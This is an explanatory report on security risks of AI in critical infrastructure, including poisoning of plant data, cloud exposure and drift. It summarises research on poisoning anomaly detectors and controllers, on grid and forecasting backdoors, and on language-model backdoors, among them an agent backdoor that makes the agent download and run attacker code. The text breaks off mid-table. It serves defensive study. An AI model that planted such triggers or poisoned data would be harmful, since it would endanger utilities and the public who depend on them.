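# Security risks of AI in critical infrastructure: poisoned training data, cloud exposure and drift after deployment

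## How AI is used in critical infrastructure and where its data comes from

Critical infrastructure means the services a society depends on from hour to hour, such as electric power, drinking water, sewage treatment, pipelines and transport. Operators of these services use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, to forecast demand, spot failing equipment, detect intruders, plan maintenance and advise control-room staff. A machine-learning model derives its rules from recorded data rather than from a programmer, so anyone who can alter the data can change the rules. The data also gives whoever stores it a detailed picture of the plant.

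The security risks fall into three groups: poisoning, cloud exposure and drift. Poisoning means that someone corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it later behaves wrongly. Cloud exposure means that outsiders can get plant data, or a route into the plant, because another company hosts the AI system. Drift means that a model that worked when it was installed can go wrong later, because the plant has changed or because retraining has changed the model. An attacker who can influence the retraining may also be able to choose how the model changes.

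### From the sensor to the business network

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, as opposed to office information technology (IT). Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort the equipment into levels from 0 to 5.

A fictional waterworks supplies a small town from one storage tank. A pump fills the tank, and one sensor measures its water level once a minute. At ten o'clock the level is 3.00 metres.

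The sensor and the pump are field devices, which belong to Level 0. The reading goes first to Level 1, where a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, starts the pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4 metres. These limits are fixed, and the PLC uses no AI to apply them. Energy, water and farming businesses all rely on PLCs, which makes the devices a target. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reported a US government warning about an active campaign against Siemens models. The attackers use AI to write their exploit scripts.

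At Level 2, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the reading from the PLC and shows it on the operator's screen. Level 3 covers the whole site. Its historian, the plant's database of past sensor readings and equipment states, stores the 3.00-metre reading with the time and the state of the pump. After a year, it holds 525,600 level readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks, where a planner might use the readings to estimate next summer's demand.

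CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies, assigns typical AI uses to each level:

| Level | Equipment | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
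| 2 | SCADA, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert the operator |
| 3 | Historian, site-wide systems | Prediction of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office work, joint analysis of OT and IT data, threat detection |

Large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and agents (which can start actions by themselves) appear mainly at the top, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the plant. Models nearer the process are mostly predictive and handle numbers. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common each one is.

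The security impact of a false reading depends on where it enters the system. A false value from the sensor reaches the PLC, the operator and every model further up. If someone writes the value straight into the historian instead, it affects only later uses of the archive, such as training a model, and not the pump or the operator's screen.

### How many operators use AI

In 2025, 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the European Union used at least one AI technology, compared with 20.0% of companies in all sectors, according to Eurostat data in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The figure does not distinguish utilities that use a chatbot to draft letters from those that use a model to monitor turbines. An S&P Global survey of energy and utilities companies does not make this distinction either. In that survey, 35% described generative AI as fully integrated across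 the organisation, and 23% said the same of pattern recognition.

Figures for industrial control systems are lower. Zupan (2024) summarised a survey of 530 industrial security professionals by the training organisation SANS, in which 10% were using AI in their control systems and 26% were using cloud technology for such systems. That survey is two years old. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) presents a newer one, which covers only AI for defending OT against cyberattack. In it, 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use such AI, while 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function. Nozomi Networks sells OT security products and co-sponsored the survey, so the 87.7% figure calls for some caution.

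Nobody seems to have a good count of the AI models that monitor or control physical processes. Even operators may not know how many they use because, as CISA points out, equipment vendors now build AI into their devices, for example to predict a power grid's frequency. CISA also notes that some of these devices need an internet connection to work.

### The life of a model

Suppose the waterworks wants a model that gives warning of leaks and tampering. An engineer collects old readings, trains the model on them, tests it, connects it to live data, watches how it does and from time to time retrains it. The risks enter at different points:

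| Step | At the waterworks | Where a risk enters |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The engineer exports a year of levels and pump states from the historian | Poisoning, if the export contains false or wrongly labelled records; cloud exposure, if it goes to an outside company |
| Training | Software fits the model to the export | Poisoning, also through datasets or ready-made models from elsewhere |
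| Testing | The engineer tries the model on records kept out of training | Poisoning can stay hidden if the test records come from the same corrupted archive |
| Deployment | The model receives a live reading every minute | Cloud exposure becomes continuous if the model runs on a provider's computers |
| Monitoring | Staff compare the alarms with what really happened | Drift, as the pump wears out or the town grows |
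| Retraining | Recent readings go into a new version | Poisoning again, now through live data; drift in the model itself |

Training data for an industrial anomaly detection model rarely comes from a single clean file. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo et al., 2026) lists historian exports, archived sensor traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs and operators' notes as sources, with automatic processing applied to the data. An attacker, a faulty script or an incorrectly recorded incident start time can corrupt the training data at any of these points while the plant keeps running normally.

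The data that a plant produces while running a model is used to train later models. For that reason, *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance led by the US National Security Agency, calls for retesting a model whenever new data enters it.

### How an anomaly detector raises an alarm

The model at the waterworks would probably be an anomaly detector, which learns how the plant normally behaves and raises an alarm when readings depart from that. Plants have plenty of normal data, but records of attacks are few and hard to collect, so researchers often train detectors on normal data alone.

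The detector starts with a prediction. Suppose the model has learned that the level rises by 2 centimetres a minute while the pump runs. From 3.00 metres at ten o'clock it predicts 3.02 metres for 10:01. The sensor then sends 3.03. The gap between measurement and prediction is the residual, in this case 0.01 metres. The detector compares the residual with a threshold, say 0.05 metres, and raises no alarm. For 10:02 it predicts 3.05 metres, but the sensor sends 2.90. The residual is now 0.15 metres, above the threshold, and the alarm goes off. Written as a formula, with *x* for the measured level, *x̂* for the predicted one and *τ* for the threshold, the detector raises an alarm at time *t* whenever

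|*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ| > *τ*

An alarm does not identify its cause. A burst main, a dirty sensor and a forged reading can all produce 2.90 metres.

A lower threshold catches smaller deviations, and so more attacks, but produces more false alarms. The waterworks takes 1,440 readings a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal readings would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and operators who get that many tend to stop checking them. Ozbek and colleagues set their thresholds using a separate batch of data in which they knew which records came from attacks. A waterworks that has never been attacked has no such data, so it must set its threshold using the size of its ordinary residuals or simulated attacks.

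Some detectors make no forecast. An autoencoder, a kind of neural network, compresses a set of readings and tries to rebuild it, and the error in the rebuilt version serves as the residual. Other detectors measure how far a new record is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, or how crowded the training data is around it. The threshold and the alarm work as before. In every design, the training data defines what counts as normal, which makes poisoning possible. If the training data contains attack records labelled "normal", the detector may learn to accept similar records later.

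### F1 score and false-negative rate

Suppose testers run the detector on 1,000 readings, 100 of which they have falsified. The detector raises 90 alarms, 80 on falsified readings and 10 on genuine ones. It misses the other 20 falsified readings.

- Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 80/90, or 0.89.
- Recall, the share of falsified readings that the detector catches, is 80/100, or 0.80.
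- The false-negative rate, the share that it misses, is 20/100, or 0.20.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall: 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or 0.84. A perfect detector scores 1.

Accuracy, the share of readings classified correctly, would be a poor measure here because a detector that never raises an alarm classifies 900 of the 1,000 readings correctly but has an F1 score of 0.

These measures can also be misleading because they usually count readings, while an operator cares about incidents. If the 100 falsified readings came from two attacks, one lasting 80 minutes and the other 20, a detector that caught only the readings from the longer attack would have a false-negative rate of 0.20, although it missed half of the attacks.

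The F1 score also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If the same detector is tested on 100,000 readings, 100 of them falsified, it still catches 80, so the false-negative rate stays at 0.20. It also still flags one genuine reading in 90, but that now produces 1,110 false alarms, and the F1 score drops from 0.84 to 0.12. A published F1 score is therefore of little use for judging how a detector will perform in daily use unless readers also know the share of attacks in the test data.

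### The SWaT testbed

Much of the research on these detectors uses SWaT, a dataset of normal operation and attacks from the Secure Water Treatment testbed. After Ozbek and colleagues cleaned the data and dropped seven variables that never changed, the dataset had 449,919 records with 44 values each. Of these records, 54,621 (12.14%) came from periods of attack.

SWaT is useful for comparing methods because its attacks are labelled, its variables depend on one another as they do in a physical process, and any research group can repeat a test on the same records. In earlier studies on SWaT, no single family of detectors always performed best.

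The dataset is less useful for predicting how a detector would perform at a working plant. Attacks make up about an eighth of the records, far more than any operator could expect to see, which inflates the F1 score. The data comes from one water-treatment process, so results may not carry over to a power grid or a gas pipeline. The recording is also finished, so it cannot show how a detector performs as pumps age and demand shifts over the years.

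How researchers divide the records also matters. For ten of their eleven detectors, Ozbek and colleagues pooled all records and split them 70/15/15 into training, threshold-setting and test data, without keeping them in time order. Nearly identical neighbouring records can then end up in both the training and test data, which probably makes the test easier. The eleventh detector works on sequences, so they kept its data in order and scored windows of 30 records, counting a window as an attack if any record in it was one. Its F1 score therefore measures something slightly different from an F1 score for single records.

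### Two joint government documents

Two sets of official guidance deal directly with these risks. Six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It is written for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The *Principles* of December 2025 cover only operational technology (OT). Nine agencies signed them, including agencies from Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. BP, Cisco and several security companies, including Nozomi Networks, contributed.

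Neither document is law. NSA and its partners present theirs as recommended practice, and a clause in the later document makes all actions under it voluntary and leaves existing legal duties in place.

The documents classify the risks differently. The May 2025 guidance divides them into three areas: the data supply chain (data and models from other parties), maliciously modified data, and data drift. It also divides a model's life into six stages, from planning to operation. Supply-chain risk applies to all six stages, malicious modification applies from data collection onward, and drift applies to the last two, when the model is in use. Under this classification, poisoning falls under the first two areas, and cloud exposure has no area of its own.

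The December 2025 guidance has ten categories, which include mundane problems such as incompatible data formats and staff losing their manual skills. Manipulated data comes under cybersecurity, and model drift has its own category. Cloud exposure again has no separate category. The agencies cover part of it under data quality, where they note that attackers can use centralised plant data to plan more precise damage, and they discuss cloud hosting later, among the difficulties of connecting AI to OT. In the guidance, "safety" always means physical safety, or protecting people and property from the process, and "security" means protecting information and information systems.

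The December document's version history has a single entry, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still cited it in October 2026 as the joint guidance on AI in OT. The next addition may come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a NIST profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, with examples including plant monitoring, diagnostic assistants and digital twins (running simulations of real equipment). So far NIST has published the plan for the profile and asked for comments. NIST is also revising the framework that the May 2025 document's six stages come from, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Readers looking for later US documents may need to search for "super intelligence", because under a presidential order of 29 September 2026 federal agencies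 are to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies.

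## Poisoned plant data before training

An engineer who trains a model on a plant's own archive usually assembles the training set once. Any false record in the set can then affect the model for as long as the plant uses it. An attacker has one chance to corrupt such a set, but gets a new chance with every update if the model keeps retraining on live data.

### How false records enter an archive

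Ozbek and colleagues describe two ways plant data can be poisoned before training. Records from an attack can be archived as normal operation because nobody labelled them, the labels cover the wrong minutes, or someone merged export files carelessly. Stored readings can also change later, when an intruder edits the historian or a faulty script distorts the values.

At the waterworks, an intruder forges the tank level from 02:00 to 03:20 one night, creating 80 false readings. The operator notes these times in the logbook, but the historian's clock runs an hour behind local time. The engineer later deletes everything between 02:00 and 03:20 by the historian's clock, which removes 20 forged readings and 60 genuine ones. The other 60 forged readings stay in the file as normal data. A colleague who merges the file with an older backup may also restore the 20 that were deleted.

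An intruder who can write to the historian can do the same thing deliberately. If the intruder only changes existing values, counting the records will not reveal the change.

Sixty records are about 0.01% of a year's readings. Experiments usually start with about 1% of the data contaminated, which for the waterworks would mean more than three and a half days of forged readings. A clerical error of that size seems unlikely in a year-long archive. In a two-week export, however, 1% is less than three and a half hours of readings, and one badly labelled incident could account for it.

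### False alarms, blind spots and backdoors

The attacker may want the detector to raise false alarms. Once a week the waterworks flushes its tank, and the level drops quickly. If the attacker deletes every flush from the archive, the detector never learns that flushing is normal and raises an alarm each week. Staff may respond by raising the threshold or ignoring the alarms, which makes a later attack more likely to go unnoticed.

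An attacker may instead want the detector to miss one kind of event. The attacker adds records in which the water level falls while the pump is running, all marked as normal. The trained detector then misses that combination whatever its cause, including an ordinary burst main. An engineer can find this flaw by testing the detector on a simulated leak, provided the test data has not been poisoned too.

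A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. The attacker might add leak records in which the level first stays at exactly 3.17 metres for three minutes. A model that looks at several minutes at a time can learn to accept a leak after that pattern and still report all other leaks. Ordinary tests would not include the pattern, so the model would pass them. The attacker usually needs access to the training data and, later, to the live readings to insert the trigger.

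Models that locate faults offer one more target, since a false location sends the repair crew to the wrong place.

### The general formula

Poisoning is a problem with two levels. The attacker chooses the data, knowing that the learner will then fit a model to it by minimising the model's error. In symbols, the attacker looks for the dataset *D′* that solves

max *H*(*θ*\*(*D′*)) over all *D′* in *B*(*D*),

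where *θ*\*(*D′*) = the *θ* that minimises (1/|*D′*|) Σ *ℓ*(*θ*, *z*), summed over all records *z* in *D′*.

*D* is the clean dataset, and *B*(*D*) contains every altered version that the contamination budget and any plausibility checks allow. *θ* is the model's settings, *ℓ* is its error on one record, and |*D′*| is the number of records in *D′*. *H* measures the harm and could count false alarms or missed leaks. For a backdoor, *H* rises with wrong outputs when the trigger is present and falls with errors when it is absent.

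A very small model shows how the levels interact. It learns one number, the rise in the tank level per minute while the pump runs, from 100 records of 2 centimetres each. The training method minimises the squared error, so the model learns the average. An attacker who can alter ten records and wants the model to learn 2.5 centimetres can set all ten to 7, because (90 × 2 + 10 × 7)/100 = 2.5. If the engineer rejects any rise above 5 centimetres, the attacker can raise the average to at most 2.3. If the method minimises the absolute error instead, the model learns the median, which stays at 2 whatever the ten records contain. The most effective false data therefore depends on the training method.

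*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) applies this idea to neural networks that calculate how much electricity generators should produce to meet a given demand. The attacker changes the demand figures in the training data so that the networks recommend more generation than necessary, keeping each change below a fixed limit to avoid attention.

Attackers can rarely solve the problem exactly for a large model, because they would have to retrain the model for each candidate dataset. In published experiments, they therefore train against a stand-in model or follow a simple rule for choosing false records.

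### Eleven anomaly detectors on contaminated data

Ozbek and colleagues used simple rules to contaminate the SWaT water-treatment data. They trained each of their eleven detectors on normal records only, then repeated the training with contamination budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. By their figures, the clean training pool for ten of the detectors held about 276,700 records, so 1% was about 2,770. They tested three kinds of contamination:

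- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the training data as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise adds small random errors to some of the normal records and leaves their number unchanged.

Three random starts for each combination gave 396 contaminated training runs and 33 clean ones. The validation and test data stayed clean. The table gives the F1 score and false-negative rate (FNR) after clean training, along with the largest loss of F1 under any contamination. The last column subtracts that loss from the clean F1 score.

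| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean FNR | Largest F1 loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error in rebuilding 30 successive records | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| LOF | How crowded the data is around a record, compared with its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| ABOD | Variation in the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
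| AE | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions in which normal data varies | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | How rare each value is for its sensor | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
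| CBLOF | Distance from clusters of normal records | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| IForest | How quickly random cuts separate a record from the rest | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre that ignores outlying records | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

Random injection did the most damage, and much of it occurred at just 1%. LOF fell from 0.876 to about 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305, and LSTM-AE from 0.881 to 0.440. The simpler autoencoder, AE, declined gradually to about 0.566 at 10%. PCA lost at most 0.045.

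The lowest scores of LOF, ABOD and KNN are about the worst possible on this test. For comparison, a detector that flagged every record would have an F1 score of about 0.22, given SWaT's share of attacks. All three also missed more than about 70% of the attack records in at least one setting. The false-negative rate alone can mislead, because a ruined detector that flags nearly everything misses very few attacks.

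Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage at low budgets, but LOF, KNN and ABOD failed as the budget grew. At 10%, this method uses roughly 72% of the attack records available for training, so it is no longer very selective. LSTM-AE withstood the injection fairly well up to 5%. Ozbek and colleagues chose the final settings of both autoencoders partly by their performance under 10% similarity-targeted injection, which may have improved the autoencoders' results here.

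Feature noise changed almost nothing, but the noise was weak, with a standard deviation only 15% of each sensor's own. For a tank level with a standard deviation of 60 centimetres, that is an error of about 9 centimetres. An attacker who shifted several sensors in the same direction for hours might do far more harm, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why detectors based on near neighbours fail

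The version of KNN tested scores a record by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record. In clean waterworks data, no record shows the level falling while the pump runs, so a forged reading of that kind is far from every training record and gets a high score. Once the training data contains five similar records, that distance shrinks to almost nothing, even if hundreds of thousands of normal records lie elsewhere. LOF and ABOD also score a record by its surroundings, which a small group of false records can change completely.

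Other detectors summarise all the data, so a few false records have little effect. HBOS sorts the values of each sensor into ten ranges and counts how many records fall into each. If 1% of the records enter a range that used to be empty, values in that range still look rare. IForest builds each of its 100 decision trees from 256 records, of which only two or three would be attack records if 1% of the data were poisoned. PCA finds the directions in which the data varies, and these move only slightly when a small share of ordinary-sized values changes.

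Poisoned data can still affect a detector that summarises. In earlier research cited by Ozbek and colleagues, Benjamin Rubinstein and others used it to distort PCA detectors. PCA was robust in this experiment, but on clean data it missed 31% of the attack records, compared with 14% for LOF. A plant that chooses PCA therefore accepts more missed attacks in exchange for protection from contamination that may never occur. PCA does train faster than KNN, taking 1.5 seconds compared with 264.

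The design of the experiment probably exaggerates how quickly the neighbour methods fail. For the ten detectors with a random split, a test record may have a near-copy from the same attack among the injected records. The detector is then tested on attacks that its training data presented as normal, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle an entirely different attack. For LSTM-AE, some injected records may even have appeared in the test data, because they came from the same pool while the test data was the second half of the attack period.

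In other ways the experiment favors the detectors. Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold on clean data, whereas a plant with a corrupted archive would probably have to use corrupted data for that too. The attacks also followed fixed rules rather than being optimized to do the most damage, so PCA could lose more than 0.045. The ranking is based on one dataset and unequal tuning. Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 and 216 configurations for the two autoencoders but kept most of the other detectors near their default settings.

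### Controllers designed from poisoned data

Some newer methods calculate a controller directly from recorded data, without first building a mathematical model of the plant. Poisoned data can make such a controller drive the plant away from its target.

In an invented case, *x* is the distance of a process from its target, *u* is the correction that the controller applies, and *x′* is the distance one step later. The true system is

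*x′* = 1.2*x* + *u*

Without correction, the distance grows by 20% a step. To find out what a correction does, the designer runs a trial. From *x* = 1, a correction of 0.1 leads to 1.3, but an attacker changes the stored result to 2.2. After similar changes to all the other records, the data suggests

*x′* = 1.2*x* + 10*u*

The poisoned data now make the correction look ten times as strong as it is. The designer therefore picks *u* = −0.12*x*, which would bring the process to its target in one step if the data were correct. In the real system it gives *x′* = 1.2*x* − 0.12*x* = 1.08*x*, so the distance from the target grows by 8% a step and doubles in about nine steps.

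This attack depends partly on which controller the designer happens to choose. A designer who picked *u* = −0.21*x* would also see a stable system in the poisoned data, but the real system would be stable too, though barely, with *x′* = 0.99*x*.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the data that the designer cannot counter by choosing a different controller. The attacker alters the apparent effect of the current state, *x*, but not that of the correction, *u*. For a system *x′* = *ax* + *bu*, the poisoned data suggests *x′* = (*a* + *δ*)*x* + *bu*, where the attacker chooses *δ*. With any controller, the real system's growth factor equals the one the designer sees minus *δ*.

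A system is stable if its growth factor lies between −1 and 1. With *δ* = −2, every controller that looks stable gives the real system a factor between 1 and 3, so the distance from the target grows. In the invented case, the designer would infer *x′* = −0.8*x* + *u* from the data and might pick *u* = 0.8*x*, which would double the real distance at every step. With a smaller shift, for example *δ* = −1.5, a designer could by chance choose a safe controller, such as one with an apparent factor of −0.75 and a real one of 0.75. A *δ* of at least 2 in either direction is therefore necessary and sufficient for this type of attack. The same calculation works for systems with many variables, where each eigenvalue (the growth factor of one pattern of movement) shifts by *δ*.

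The attacker needs to read the recorded inputs and alter the recorded states, but does not need to know the system's equations or the design method. Digge and colleagues describe the attack as a game in which the attacker moves first and the designer responds, which has the same two-level structure as the general formula.

A crude version of the attack changes only the result of each step, which leaves contradictions in the data. The reading at 10:01, for example, is both the result of the step from 10:00 and the starting point of the next step, so it ends up with two values. This may go unnoticed if the archive stores each step as a separate pair of readings. For continuous records, Digge and colleagues give an algorithm that carries every change forward, so that the false history is one a real system could have produced.

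They tested both versions on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs, using 15 steps of data. In each case the design software reported that the controller was stable, but the simulated reactor ran out of control. Moderate measurement noise did not prevent this.

The proof is strong, but it covers only linear systems in which sensors measure every state variable. An engineer who knows the reactor's normal range might well notice the false history despite its consistency, because in the simulation it moved away from the true one within a few steps and kept growing exponentially. In conventional design, the engineer first builds a model of the plant and can compare it with known physics, which gives another chance to catch the fraud.

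### Backdoors in grid fault detection

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted a backdoor in a model that detects voltage faults in a power grid. The model compares a snapshot of the network with written descriptions of possible conditions and selects the closest match. The researchers simulated excessive voltage, voltage drops and normal operation on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network for local electricity distribution.

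During training, a second neural network learned to add a trigger, made up of small changes, to normal snapshots that kept their "no fault" description. When the attacker later added the trigger to a snapshot of a real fault, the model tended to classify it as normal. On snapshots without a trigger, the backdoored model was right 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the clean model, so an operator who had never seen the clean model would have little reason to suspect anything.

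This is weak evidence for a danger to real grids. All the data came from simulation, and the attacker supplied between 10% and 40% of the training samples. The attacker also took part in the training and received information about the model's errors, which goes well beyond editing an archive. Jean and Kuniyilh report the trigger's success only in charts, and they tested no defence. The study shows that a fault detector can contain a hidden backdoor under conditions that favour the attacker, but it gives little idea of how often an attacker with access only to the historian would succeed.

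### Poisoned load forecasts

Electricity companies forecast demand to decide how much power to generate or buy. The simplest way to corrupt a forecast is to change past demand figures. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) models such attacks by raising or lowering a randomly chosen share of the records by a set percentage, then fitting a standard regression model to the data. If an attacker raises 30% of the figures by 20%, average demand in the data rises by about 6%, and so does the average forecast. The company then pays for electricity nobody needs. If the attacker lowers the figures instead, the company has too little electricity to meet demand.

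*Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study. In federated learning, each building trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's settings to a server, which averages them. The server never receives the data, so it cannot check it for false records.

The researchers used half-hourly readings from 20 Australian homes, mostly in pairs with one attacker each. The attacker altered its own consumption history before training, and the researchers measured how much worse the forecasts became for the honest home. They compared random noise with noise from a small neural network trained to mislead a stand-in forecasting model. The second method is a practical approximation to the two-level problem.

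| Largest change to a normalised reading | Increase in load error, random noise | Increase in load error, learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 | 4.4% | 19.6% |
| ±0.6 | 13.7% | 25.9% |
| ±0.9 | 20.1% | 45.7% |

The study's headline figure, an increase of 131%, applies to forecasts of solar power. Sievers and colleagues suggest that a false pattern spreads more easily in solar data because output follows a similar pattern from one home to the next. For load forecasts, the strongest learned noise raised the error by 62% in a simple neural network and by 38% in one that combines several specialised parts.

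These increases come from a deliberately harsh test in which half of the participants are attackers. When the researchers enlarged the groups to five participants, the strongest attacks raised the load error by only 3.3% with random noise and 1.1% with learned noise. A change of 0.9 is also nearly the full range of a sensor if the readings were scaled from 0 to 1, as is common. Forecasts for single homes don't show what would happen to a citywide forecast, where individual habits largely cancel out.

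Sievers and colleagues also built a backdoor triggered by the time of day. The attacker corrupted only readings between 10:30 and 12:30. During those two hours, the honest homes' load error rose by 13.8% with random noise and 9.1% with learned noise, compared with 4.5% and 1.9% at other times. The attacker doesn't need a second intrusion to trigger this backdoor, because the time window recurs every day.

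The damage from a forecasting error depends on its timing as well as its size. An error at three in the morning may cost nothing, while the same error just before the evening peak can leave batteries empty. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this difference to build GridTroj, an attack on forecasts for small energy sources such as rooftop solar panels. GridTroj first finds the hours when a wrong forecast would do the most damage. It then searches past data for patterns that would cause high costs in those hours and trains the forecasting model to predict a modified version of one when a trigger appears. The false forecast looks plausible because it resembles something that really happened.

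In simulations of four local grids, the operator used the forecasts to schedule batteries and buy power. Operating costs were on average 1.3% above the lowest possible level with a clean model and 18.5% above it with a GridTroj model whose backdoor was triggered. In a separate voltage-control task, the share of voltages outside the permitted range rose from 0.12% to 0.80%. Without the trigger, the backdoored model forecast almost as well as a clean one. On one grid, its average error was 0.172, compared with 0.163 for the clean model. Two anomaly detectors applied to the poisoned data did hardly better than guessing.

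The main uncertainty is how much control the attacker needs. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the design of the forecasting model, but in their experiments they trained the model and the trigger generator together, with a method that favours the attack. A utility that trained its own model on the poisoned data might end up with a weaker backdoor. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), a study of backdoors in forecasting models more generally, assumes a more restricted attacker, who can change the whole training set but does not know the type of model or how its owner will train it.

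## Poisoned outside datasets, models and documents

The waterworks could end up with a poisoned model even if every record in its historian is correct, because much of what it uses comes from outside. It might buy a leak detector that the vendor trained on other utilities' data, download a public weather dataset to improve its demand forecasts, or pay for an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers questions from pump manuals and repair records. The suppliers often rely on outside material too. NSA and its partners warn that compromised data can affect a model trained on it and every later model built on that one.

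An engineer can plot a year of tank levels and look for oddities, but a language model is trained on more text than anyone could read, most of which developers collect from the public web.

### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model. They were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%.

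The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They normally used 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

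Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger, which Anthropic gives as the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, they gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

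The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

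### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If an attacker had to supply 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would require 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the study's average length. A model trained on twice as much data would require twice as many. If 250 documents are enough regardless of dataset size, a larger dataset makes the attack easier because it draws on more websites where an attacker could place them.

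The result also weakens the case for NSA's advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model forgets them. In one unusual case, clean data helped the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs in which a small model learned to reply in German from poisoned number sequences. The rate of German replies peaked at 88% to 98% with equal amounts of clean and poisoned examples, but poisoned examples alone produced none. The effect may be specific to this setup, because training on mostly poisoned data was close to unstable in these runs and the effect disappeared when general instruction data replaced the clean sequences.

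The amount of poisoned text can vary from one document to another, however. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one web page into a dataset can make the page longer.

The percentage still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with clean ones of the same design. If *ε* is the corrupted share of the data, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text followed roughly

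Δ ≈ *Cε*ᵃ

where *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it has trained. A fixed number of corrupted documents therefore does less and less damage as the dataset grows.

Both patterns occur in the small models used for most operational tasks in infrastructure. Five similar forged readings can be enough to mislead a KNN detector, however large the dataset, whereas the error in a model that learns an average depends on the share of false records. The figure of 250 comes from language models learning to write gibberish, so it doesn't apply to either of these models.

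### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Souly and colleagues also did not give their pretrained models the instruction and safety training that turns a language model into an assistant. However, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German.

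In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and put the models through the full sequence of later training. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could come up in that company's normal work without any action by the attacker.

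The table shows how often the attack worked after all training stages. The agent tried each task 32 times, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt contained the attacker's command, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string in planted text |
|---|---|---|
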